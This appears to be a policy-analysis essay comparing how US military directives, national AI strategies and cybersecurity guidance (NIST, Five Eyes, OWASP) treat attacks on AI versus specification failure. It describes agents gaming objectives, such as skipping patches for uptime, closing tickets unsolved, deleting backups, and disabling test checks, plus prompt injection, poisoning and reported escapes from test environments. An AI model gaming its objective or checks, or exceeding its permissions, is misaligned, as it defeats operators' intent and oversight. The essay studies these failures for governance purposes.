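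Testing might catch the problem. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its written requirements and "validation" for checking that it does what its users need. The directive rightly demands both, because only validation can reveal that the requirements themselves were wrong. For AI, however, it requires tests to confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the design requirement for the gun is to destroy 95% of hostile drones, a gun that also shoots friendly drones passes easily. Testers would discover the fault only if they flew friendly drones as well, and the gun's makers may leave these out of the test, as they did when designing the score.

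The clause closest to requiring an examination of the objective was added in 2023. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, "consistent with commander and operator intent". One example the clause gives of what they should examine is the logic by which the weapon selects and engages targets. Examining that logic in the depot gun would reveal the missing 9 points.

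But those officials might never review the gun. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The depot gun qualifies if an operator supervises it. There are reasons for the exemption, since such defences have little time to react and a person can intervene. But the duty to make AI resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" has no such exemption, so an exempt gun must still resist an enemy's false signals even though the explicit check on its targeting logic no longer applies.

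The remedies in the directive suit specification failure better. Before a reviewed weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors", and the ethical principles require a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Reprogramming is the right repair for the depot gun, but it is risky because small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, as Wood and Hamilton point out. A new score might stop the gun from shooting at supply drones but also make it ignore slow hostile ones. The directive requires further testing after changes, and a new senior review if a previously approved weapon's algorithms change substantially. Wood and Hamilton observe that such testing can take longer than building the next version.

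The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and every system that isn't a weapon, so it doesn't cover an agent that manages a military server.

### Confusion or a sensible catch-all

The drafters had a good reason for a broad definition. The directive exists to prevent unintended engagements, and such an engagement destroys a supply drone whether an enemy or a bad score caused it. Officers need to stop the gun before they know why it is firing, so a definition that required them to establish the cause first would be dangerous. A closed list of causes would miss any that nobody had thought of in 2012. According to Wood and Hamilton, the legal review, the senior policy review and the test programme for a new weapon also draw on the same evidence, even though they are meant to answer different questions.

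The weakness is in the examples, which include half a dozen kinds of enemy action but no badly chosen objective. People who plan tests from a list will plan for what is on it. The omission was understandable in 2012, when programmers wrote most targeting rules by hand and could read them back. It is harder to defend for a weapon that learned its behaviour by maximising a score. There is no public record of a test programme that missed a specification failure because of this wording, so the harm is only a plausible inference.

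The definition is sensible as a broad term for outcomes, but its examples have become a slightly misleading list of causes. Adding "objectives that do not match commanders' intent" to the examples would fix most of the problem, and the broad term could stay.

### Steerability and incidents in the June 2026 memorandum

The memorandum that ordered the update applies to AI across US national security agencies, and its terms are more precise than the directive's. The White House requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each word. Reliability means performing without failure under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum defines "AI security" separately, in terms of confidentiality,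 integrity and availability.

Steerability is the most interesting of these because it concerns objectives directly. It means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This addresses one of the two gaps that produce specification failures, the gap between the written objective and the learned one. An agent that should have learned "keep the server patched and running" but learned "never restart the server" is badly steered. The definition doesn't address the other gap, between the intended objective and the written one, because it takes the objectives as given. The agent that maximises raw uptime therefore counts as steerable, since it pursues exactly the objective the company gave it.

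Under the four patterns, these definitions count as a partial separation. A reader can tell security from steerability, and neither depends on the other. The memorandum does not maintain this separation throughout. Its definition of "AI incident response" describes an incident as an intentional or unintentional "performance degradation", or a loss or spillage of data, with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. The definition includes both hostile and accidental causes but groups them together.

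The word "degradation" is a larger problem, because a system's measured performance usually goes up when it games its specification. The uptime agent scores higher when it skips the patch, and the depot gun destroys more hostile drones than a careful gun would. Staff who watch the written measure would see no incident. Directive 3000.09 is older and vaguer, but it handles this better: both cases would count as incidents because its definition refers to a loss of *intended* functionality.

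The memorandum also calls for a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, and it is meant to produce a set of baseline security practices. If the officials who write the strategy keep to that purpose, they will cover specification failures only where these breach one of the three properties, which would absorb specification failure into security. Another provision lets them cover more, since it adds reliability and interoperability to the three.

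One clause groups commercial entities with adversaries. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Concern about depending on a supplier is reasonable, but the supplier is also the party most likely to find and repair a specification failure, usually by retraining the model. The clause would prohibit a material repair made without approval, just as it prohibits sabotage.

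### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is a more typical national strategy, with a long list of actions for many agencies. Four passages discuss AI failure, and they do not follow one pattern.

The passage on "secure-by-design" technology begins with adversarial inputs, and gives data poisoning and privacy attacks as examples. It then commits the government to protecting its AI systems against "spurious or malicious inputs". A malicious input comes from an opponent, but a spurious one might be either a forgery or an accident, such as a faulty sensor reading or a mislabelled record. The phrase therefore covers both attacks and accidents. It does not cover specification failure, because both adjectives describe inputs, and when the uptime agent skips a patch, every input is genuine and harmless. On a strict reading, the passage omits specification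 failure, even though its wording seems to merge it with attack.

The passage on critical infrastructure distinguishes more clearly between causes. AI systems there should have instruments that detect "performance shifts" and should also alert their operators to possible malicious activity, such as poisoning or adversarial examples. Performance can shift for any reason, so these instruments might detect an agent whose behaviour drifts, but they would not detect one that has pursued the wrong objective from the start, because its performance would not shift.

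A third passage, under the heading of interpretability, control and robustness, describes a problem that can arise without an adversary. Engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Specification failure would fit most naturally here, since interpretability research might one day let engineers inspect a learned objective. But the passage describes the problem as unpredictability, and specification failures can be entirely predictable. For example, anyone who reads the uptime agent's reward function can predict what it will do every week.

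"Robustness" also changes its meaning within a few lines. The heading and one of the recommendations use the word alone, while the DARPA programme is to advance "adversarial robustness". A manager with a budget for adversarial robustness could spend all of it on resistance to attack, and specification failure would then be left out of the only passage broad enough to cover it.

The fourth passage, on incident response, opens with the broad condition "if systems fail". Most of the actions it recommends are cybersecurity measures: changes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's playbooks, work with cybersecurity companies and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities. The U.S. federal government also wants security officers to consult chief AI officers, who might recognise a bad objective. Otherwise, the passage applies procedures designed for intrusions to failures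 in general, so it begins with merging and ends with something close to absorption.

Overall, the plan separates attack from unpredictability and hardly mentions objectives, partly because a strategy that assigns work to agencies needs exact definitions less than a directive does. The third passage is still broad enough for an official to pursue research on specification failure under it.

### Other governments and international reports

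Several well-known documents separate attacks from specification failures more clearly. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure sort AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation. The division between the second and third categories closely matches the distinction between failures that require an opponent and failures that don't. The third category also includes problems such as poor maintenance, but it is clearly where an operator should record a badly chosen objective. The guidelines show that security officials can make this distinction, so security agency authorship does not by itself explain why other documents merge the two kinds of failure.

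The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control over AI systems as a malfunction, separate from anything an opponent does. Malicious use mainly means using a working AI system to harm other people, as with a forged video. Attacks on AI systems have no category of their own. The report therefore separates specification failure from hostile intent but does not contrast it with adversarial attack.

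China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its application, or as a wider consequence of its use. A poisoned model and a model with a bad reward both have faults in the technology itself, so they fall into the same top-level category, even if the subcategories distinguish them.

Military documents other than the directive share a vocabulary of principles. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 keeps the alliance's principles of responsible use, which closely resemble the Pentagon's. One of them, governability, covers unintended behaviour and the ability to switch a system off, without covering the causes of that behaviour. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, puts into practice a set of principles that group reliability, robustness and security under one heading. This grouping is harmless if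 assessors test each property separately. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. "Imperfect alignment" could mean AI systems with the wrong goals or merely offices that have not agreed with one another.

### Whether merging is common

A few prominent documents cannot show how often governments merge the two causes, and those documents differ in how they treat them. A systematic count would be better evidence. The obvious source for one is AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, whose editors tag each document by the risks and governance strategies it addresses. AGORA's entry for the Department of Defense directive has seven tags for risk factors and ten for governance strategies, but a second editor has not yet checked any of them.

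Even complete and well-checked tags would provide only part of the information needed, because a tag records that a subject appears but not how the text relates it to other subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editors tagged 100 documents, 30 for attacks alone and 50 for both attacks and misaligned objectives. The 30 would be a fair estimate of how many documents omit misaligned objectives. The 50 would include every document that merges the two subjects, absorbs one into the other, or separates them. The homeland security guidelines and Directive 3000.09 could therefore have identical tags.

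The MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomy has separate categories for attacks on AI systems and for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's own, so researchers who code documents with it have already separated the two themselves. Their counts can show how much attention each risk gets. A low count for misaligned goals would suggest that the documents omit a risk they should cover, but it might equally reflect documents about subjects such as privacy or hiring, where nobody would expect the topic.

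To count how often documents merge the two causes, coders would have to go passage by passage, find each definition or requirement that covers both, and record whether the text gives them different names or different remedies. Two coders should do this independently, because the hard cases depend on single words. For example, a coder could misread "spurious or malicious inputs" as covering both causes, but objectives are not inputs, and only the word "intended" brings specification failure into the directive's definition.

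## How cybersecurity frameworks treat specification failure

Cybersecurity agencies' documents name specification failure more directly than defence directives and national strategies do. In 2026 two of them used the term "specification gaming", and another defined a type of incident that involves no attacker. But the agencies mostly treat specification failure as a security risk, and this affects which failures they count and which remedies they recommend.

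### The January 2026 request for information

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists three new risks that come from the machine-learning models inside AI agents: attacks, planted backdoors, and the behaviour of uncompromised models. That behaviour "may nonetheless pose a threat" to confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when a model games its specification.

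The list follows the no-opponent test because it separates attacks and backdoors, which need an opponent, from failures by uncompromised models, which do not. However, the passage is a case of absorption because it counts such a failure only if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional properties of information security.

The condition excludes some specification failures, while the category also includes failures of other kinds.

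| What an uncompromised agent does | Specification failure? | In NIST's category of uncompromised models? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a flaw unpatched to protect its uptime score | Yes | Yes, because intruders could use the flaw |
| Closes helpdesk tickets without solving anything, because its score counts closed tickets | Yes | No |
| Misreads an address and sends the payroll file to a stranger | No, a failure of capability | Yes, because it exposes confidential data |

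The uptime agent fits NIST's category only because the definition uses the word "threat". Skipping a patch does not in itself breach any of the three properties, so a definition that required a breach would have excluded the agent until an intruder exploited the unpatched flaw.

In its news release about the request, NIST described the risk differently, as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". That phrase can wrongly include poisoned models. An agent that learned from an attacker's fake training records to skip patches needs no adversarial input when it fails, yet an attacker caused the failure. The request's own word, "uncompromised", is better because it takes account of the model's whole history, including training, and so excludes this agent.

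Neither version has a rule for failures with two causes. For example, an attacker might flood the server with junk requests so that an agent with too small a penalty skips a long update. This is an attack, but the model is uncompromised. A commenter could reasonably have discussed this case under either heading.

The rest of the request is mostly about attacks. Its summary warns of "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", and none of its questions mentions objectives or specification gaming. Its only example of a control inside the model is robustness to prompt injection. A few questions are broad enough to cover both causes, including one on how to undo an agent's unwanted actions. Another asks what fields outside AI and cybersecurity could contribute, so a safety engineer could have proposed hazard analysis. NIST had the legal authority to ask about more than attacks, since the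 statute it cites covers research on AI systems' "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks".

### The responses to the request

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive responses to its request for information. In NIST's own analysis, published as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present "novel security threats", that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The abstract groups all the risks as security threats and mentions neither specification gaming nor misaligned objectives. An abstract is too short to show how much attention these failures received, but an official who read only the abstract would not learn that NIST had asked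 about failures without an attacker.

### The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

The server example comes from May 2026 guidance by six cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

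The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Specification failure comes under behaviour. The agencies explain that an agent may meet its goal as literally stated through a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose or creates a security hole. They call this specification gaming and illustrate it with the uptime agent.

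This definition is correct, and the word "or" makes it broader than NIST's category. It includes shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a goal without creating a vulnerability, so it covers the agent that closes tickets without solving anything. The same passage covers agents that misread ambiguous instructions. Prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial examples are in a separate passage headed "Malicious exploitation and behaviour", so a reader who gets as far as the subheadings can tell the two causes apart.

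The example that introduces the group, however, describes an attack. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. Without the insider, the agent would have installed only the patch. The remedy is a stricter check on who may order a deletion, and the agent's objective would not need to change.

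Each of the five groups has such a scenario, and none shows a specification failure. Malicious actors cause the damage in the privilege and design scenarios, and an insider causes it in the behaviour scenario. The structural scenario begins with a flaw in how several agents divide work and ends with a tool that is "malicious or misconfigured". The accountability scenario has no attacker, but it concerns the difficulty of tracing a wrong decision through a chain of agents. Someone who reads only the scenarios would conclude that agents misbehave because of intruders, excessive permissions or poor coordination.

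The guidance also uses "rogue agents" to mean agents that an attacker has taken over within a group of agents, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with the supply chain. In ordinary speech, a rogue agent is one that disobeys its own side. An agent that logs in to a supplier's server with an old password, without anyone having interfered with it, would not be rogue under the guidance's definition, and a manager who searched the document for advice on such an agent would find advice on attackers.

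The agencies recommend handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, because "the distinction between AI and non-AI security risks increasingly disappears". But whether a system uses AI is a separate question from whether an attack or a specification failure caused the harm. The agencies are largely right about attacks, since AI agents run on ordinary computers and networks, and a stolen password works the same way whether it belongs to an agent or a clerk. Their argument is weaker for specification failure. An ordinary update script can also follow a bad rule, but it does not look for new ways to raise a score, as an AI agent can. The agencies acknowledge elsewhere in their guidance that agents pose risks beyond those of traditional software, and that rules designed for people do not always suit agents.

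The guidance defines adversarial attack and specification failure separately, but its general approach treats specification failure as part of security. The recommendations show how much this matters in practice.

### Which causes the recommended practices address

The guidance contains roughly 120 recommended practices, and only one names specification gaming. The agencies arrange the practices by stage, from design to operation, but readers can usually tell which cause a practice would address.

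| Cause addressed | Examples of recommended practices |
|---|---|
| Attack | Filter inputs for prompt injection; authenticate messages between agents; verify third-party components; make agents prove that they are running unmodified code |
| Specification failure | Use reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming; write clear objectives with "do-not-do" rules; search for loopholes before release |
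| Either | Limit privileges; require human approval for high-impact actions; monitor for goal drift; keep an earlier version to return to; expand the agent's autonomy in stages |

The practice that covers specification gaming is also the one that would best fix the server agent. Reward modelling means training a separate model to score an agent's behaviour as people would. In adversarial testing, the developer's own testers look for situations in which the agent misbehaves. The agencies add that developers should include "security constraints alongside performance goals". A penalty for leaving a flaw open is one such constraint, but the agencies do not explain how to set it. A penalty that is too small fails only when an update is slow, so testers would have to try long updates as well as short ones.

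This advice is in a part of the guidance intended mainly for developers and vendors of agents. The company that tells a finished agent to maximise uptime is an operator, and the closest equivalent for operators is the advice to write clear objectives with explicit prohibitions. That helps if the prohibitions cover every route to the same result. An agent told never to disable updates could leave them on but keep postponing the restart.

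Monitoring for goal drift works better against other problems than against specification failure. The agencies describe it as comparing an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications". The uptime agent would pass this check because the company approved the objective of maximising uptime. The comparison would be more useful if a planted message had replaced the agent's goal, or if the agent had gradually changed its own goal.

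Human approval has a similar weakness. The guidance recommends it where mistakes are costly, such as system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records. These are all actions, but the uptime agent fails by not restarting the server. If the agent has to change a setting to stop the updates, an approval rule that covers the setting will catch it, but if it can leave the update waiting, nobody receives a request to approve.

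The guidance does include a method that handles inaction well. Under the heading "Defend against future risks", the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, along with its security extension. For each control action, an analyst using STPA asks whether taking it or failing to take it could cause harm. The analysis would therefore include "the agent does not install the update" before anyone knew why that might happen. The agencies advise using the method for safety and security concerns together. It would have been more prominent among the practices for deploying agents, where the agencies advise starting with threat modelling.

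The agencies' general recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access to critical systems. This limits the damage from both attacks and specification failures, without anyone having to determine which occurred. A company that followed this advice would probably not have put an agent in charge of patching an important server. The gaps in the other recommended practices matter most to organisations that have already given agents riskier tasks or broader access than the agencies advise.

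### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The guidance refers readers to two public catalogues for threat modelling. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community of security specialists, publishes one. The US research organisation MITRE maintains the other, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS).

ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by what they are trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Because each technique presupposes an adversary, the uptime agent does not fit naturally into the catalogue. This omission follows from the catalogue's purpose, which is clear from its full name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems.

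OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026 is less consistent. The first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers attackers who redirect an agent's objectives. The last, "Rogue Agents", describes agents that are malicious or compromised, but its examples include reward hacking, in which an agent told to reduce cloud costs deletes the backups. This is a specification failure, which the entry's own description excludes, because nobody has compromised the agent. The Five Eyes agencies use "rogue agents" only for compromised agents, so two organisations that exchanged reports about "rogue agents" could be counting different things.

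The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also criticise the catalogues. They observe that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language models focus on those models' vulnerabilities, and so may miss some "attack vectors unique to agentic AI". Their concern is with missing attacks, and they do not mention that an agent's goals can be wrong even when no one has attacked it.

### Anthropic's claim about NIST's documents

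Responding to NIST's request, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, argued more broadly that NIST's frameworks for securing AI cover only outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it. In the company's view, neither threat describes a working, uncompromised agent that causes harm within its permissions. This claim concerns only guidance on the security of AI systems and does not rule out that NIST had considered such failures elsewhere.

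The company gives three examples. A user who wants to delete one person's emails from the past month words the request ambiguously, and the agent deletes every email that person ever sent and everyone else's from that month. An agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters it is allowed to read.

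None of these cases involves an opponent, and in each the user's written instructions or permissions failed to capture what the user wanted. In the salary case, Anthropic argues that the agent did not technically breach confidentiality because it had permission to read every document, though the employees whose salaries it worked out might disagree. On Anthropic's reading, the condition in NIST's request could exclude this obvious failure from the category NIST created for uncompromised agents.

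Anthropic supports its claim with the scope of several documents, and other evidence bears on three of them.

| Document | Subject | Treatment of specification failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks on machine learning | Outside its scope |
| AI 800-1 (drafts of 2024 and 2025) | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Outside its scope |
| AI 600-1 (2024) | Risks of generative AI | Named in the draft and removed from the final version |

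AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, sets out a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. According to Anthropic, its executive summary excludes failures caused by design flaws rather than adversaries. Slides by Vassilev, the lead author, make the same distinction between "adversarial" risks, which motivated opponents cause deliberately, and "inherent" ones, such as errors, hallucinations and implementation flaws. For inherent risks, the slides refer readers to other standards. The first one listed is NIST's profile for the secure development of generative AI, but as Anthropic notes, that profile excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. A company looking there for help with its uptime agent would instead find advice on building software securely.

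NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024 and a second in January 2025. "Dual-use" models are general-purpose models that can be used for harmful ends as well as useful ones. Anthropic quotes a footnote in the second draft that excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, made a compatible criticism a year before Anthropic, noting that the draft did not explain how to reduce accidental harms. It also accepted that a single document could not practically cover every type of risk. That is a fair defence of both AI 100-2 and AI 800-1, whose limits are clear from their titles.

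The defence is weaker for AI 600-1, a general profile of the risks of generative AI. Its April 2024 draft had a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In its June *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called for a separate category for misalignment, which it defined as an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour failing to match human values, intentions or expectations. NIST's final version, published in July, kept "Human-AI Configuration" but removed the wording about goals and limited the category to how people relate to AI, for example by trusting it too much or becoming emotionally attached to it.

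The draft put specification failure in an odd place, since an agent can pursue the wrong objective while nobody is interacting with it. But it did name the problem, and the document was not limited to attackers or misuse. In this case an edit removed the mention, and that omission is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim.

The evidence against the claim is weaker. The request for comment that Anthropic was answering did itself mention uncompromised models, but it is not a framework and offers no remedies. NIST has also examined models that cheat on tests of their abilities. It uses the term "grader gaming" for exploiting a gap or misspecification in how a test is scored, and found models that disabled checks in the code or added logic just to pass particular tests. This is specification gaming, but NIST treats it as a threat to the accuracy of evaluations, so a company worried about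 its server would have little reason to consult this work.

Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in how NIST describes these failures. It says the examples are neither "bugs in the conventional sense" nor user errors, a description that favors a developer whose agent has deleted a customer's email. It also asks NIST for a shared vocabulary instead of a "bright-line test", and warns that overly prescriptive rules could slow the technology down. The slides, the comments from the two nonprofits and the final text of AI 600-1 nevertheless all support its account of the documents. Its suggestion that nothing malfunctioned is more questionable, because a developer could train an agent to ask before deleting email on an ambiguous instruction, and a customer might reasonably call the lack of that training a defect.

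### The October 2026 definition of a control incident

Anthropic's claim was substantially right in March 2026 but is now out of date. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.

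The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Under a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed, and so are not the primary cause of a control incident. This definition is very close to the no-opponent test and separates the two causes more clearly than any of the other security documents here.

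The definition also drops the requirement of a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agencies' examples of incidents include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment. They add that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. In the case of the agent that used an old password to take a patch from a supplier's server, the company therefore has a control incident and the supplier has a cybersecurity incident, and neither has to decide whether the agent was an "attacker".

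The uptime agent fits the definition less easily. The company told it to maximise uptime, and skipping patches is the best way to do that, so one could argue that the operator directed the action. But the definition also covers "implicit" policies, and any company would say that it expected its server to be patched. The agencies do not resolve the question. Their definition applies more clearly to agents that go beyond their instructions than to agents that faithfully follow bad ones.

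The recommended controls reflect this emphasis. Of the ten technical controls under the first practice, one directly addresses the specification, recommending that operators give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any restrictions. Most of the others limit what an agent can reach or do, for example by restricting its network access to an approved list. Such limits would have stopped the login to the supplier's server, but they would not make the uptime agent install a patch.

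The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST has begun to extend the distinction further. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes a new report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, which ordinary companies whose AI systems have badly chosen objectives are more likely to use.

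## Why policy writers merge the two

NIST, NSA and CISA separated attacks from an agent's own uninstructed actions with a short definition and a footnote, so suitable wording cannot be very hard to find. Drafters seldom explain their choice of terms in public, so most evidence about their reasons is indirect. It comes from the order of events and from comparing documents that had similar purposes but treated the two causes differently.

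### Words that cover both causes

In machine learning, "robustness" can mean withstanding an attacker or coping with ordinary changes, such as fog in front of a camera. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* uses the word in both senses. "Resilience" is just as broad, and either word is convenient for a writer who wants one term for a dependable system.

Neither word fits specification failure well. The agent that maximises raw uptime is robust in the ordinary sense, because it skips patches under all conditions. A writer who relies on "robustness" will therefore tend to group attacks with accidents and leave out specification failure, much as the 2025 AI Action Plan does with the phrase "spurious or malicious inputs".

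"Safety" is even vaguer. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* found experts agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but they differed on AI safety. Some took it to mean only that a system works reliably, while others included deepfakes and bias. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* notes that some security researchers even treat safety as a part of security. It describes a hypothetical case in which academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming they will cover attackers, but officials use the word more narrowly and write rules that don't.

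*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. If vocabulary caused writers to merge adversarial attack and specification failure, Chinese documents should merge them more often than English ones. The Center does not compare documents, and the examples already discussed do not settle the question. China's 2025 framework groups a poisoned model with a badly chosen reward, but the Pentagon's directive merges the two causes just as much, even though English has separate words for safety and security.

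A fair test would compare documents of the same type, such as military directives. The coders would have to read them in the original language, because a translator has to choose "safety" or "security" each time *ānquán* appears and could add a distinction that the Chinese text lacks. The ambiguity of the words is well documented, but without such a test, its effect on policy is conjecture.

### Mandates and existing lists of controls

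Cybersecurity agencies have authority over security incidents. US law defines an incident, in part, as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Officials who want to act on an agent that games its objective therefore have a reason to describe it as a threat to one of those properties, whether or not that is the most natural description. NIST's January 2026 request for information describes it this way. The match with the legal definition suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters chose their wording for this reason.

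Agencies also have long lists of security controls that they can extend. The most common position among responses to the request was that NIST should extend its own. Wallsten and Oh Lam name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the trade association USTelecom among the organisations that wanted additions to existing NIST publications instead of a separate framework. The trade group TechNet, in a comment quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, asked for "alignment with existing risk management frameworks", meaning consistency between documents rather than anything about an agent's goals.

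These responses are weaker evidence than they look. NIST had pointed respondents to its existing publications and asked whether they needed extending, which encouraged the answer it got. The responses also arrived in March, too late to influence the request's wording, so they can help explain why absorption might continue but not how it began.

Whether extending a framework merges the two problems depends on which framework NIST extends. Its AI Risk Management Framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* notes that the framework recommends drawing on fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. The uptime agent would fit under safety. Some respondents also wanted additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls,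 where a bad objective would have to count as a security or privacy problem.

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA cited existing cybersecurity documents for nine of the ten technical controls. The exception is the advice on stating a task's scope, the only control that directly addresses the specification. The agencies apparently had no existing entry to cite for it, but they included it anyway. This suggests that existing lists make specification failure easier to overlook but don't prevent anyone from adding it.

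Policy writers who find the existing frameworks inadequate do not always distinguish attacks from specification failures more clearly. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, also found the frameworks inadequate, but the gap it described was about attackers, who could reuse methods that already work against conventional AI to make agents take harmful actions.

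### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The Center for AI Policy saw the change as narrowing the focus to harms with a clear perpetrator, which would leave out systems that malfunction by themselves.

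Kyle's fuller statement ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), answered part of that criticism. He said that risks could come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and called the institute critical to dealing with those risks.

The institute's later work supports Kyle's promise. Its research agenda, as summarised by the trade association techUK (2025), included methods for keeping misaligned systems under control. That summer the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI act as intended, with an initial £15 million (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). In a UK government press release at the launch, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million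 and awarded its first grants to 60 projects (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

The language changed more than the work did. That second press release calls alignment "crucial for the security of advanced AI systems", and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes the question of how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". An agent that closes helpdesk tickets without solving anything doesn't threaten collective security, although research funded for the larger danger might also help with the smaller one. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* keeps the causes apart, listing misuse by adversaries separately from developers' loss of control over their systems. The case for funding therefore tends to absorb specification failure into security,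 even though the research programme separates the two problems.

In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce directed the centre towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also assigned it to look for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, but the statement did not mention misalignment. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a sign that innovation and speed now mattered more than reducing long-term risks.

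Seven months after the renaming, the American centre named specification gaming and misaligned objectives in its request for information. But its yearly allocation was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much work on misalignment continues.

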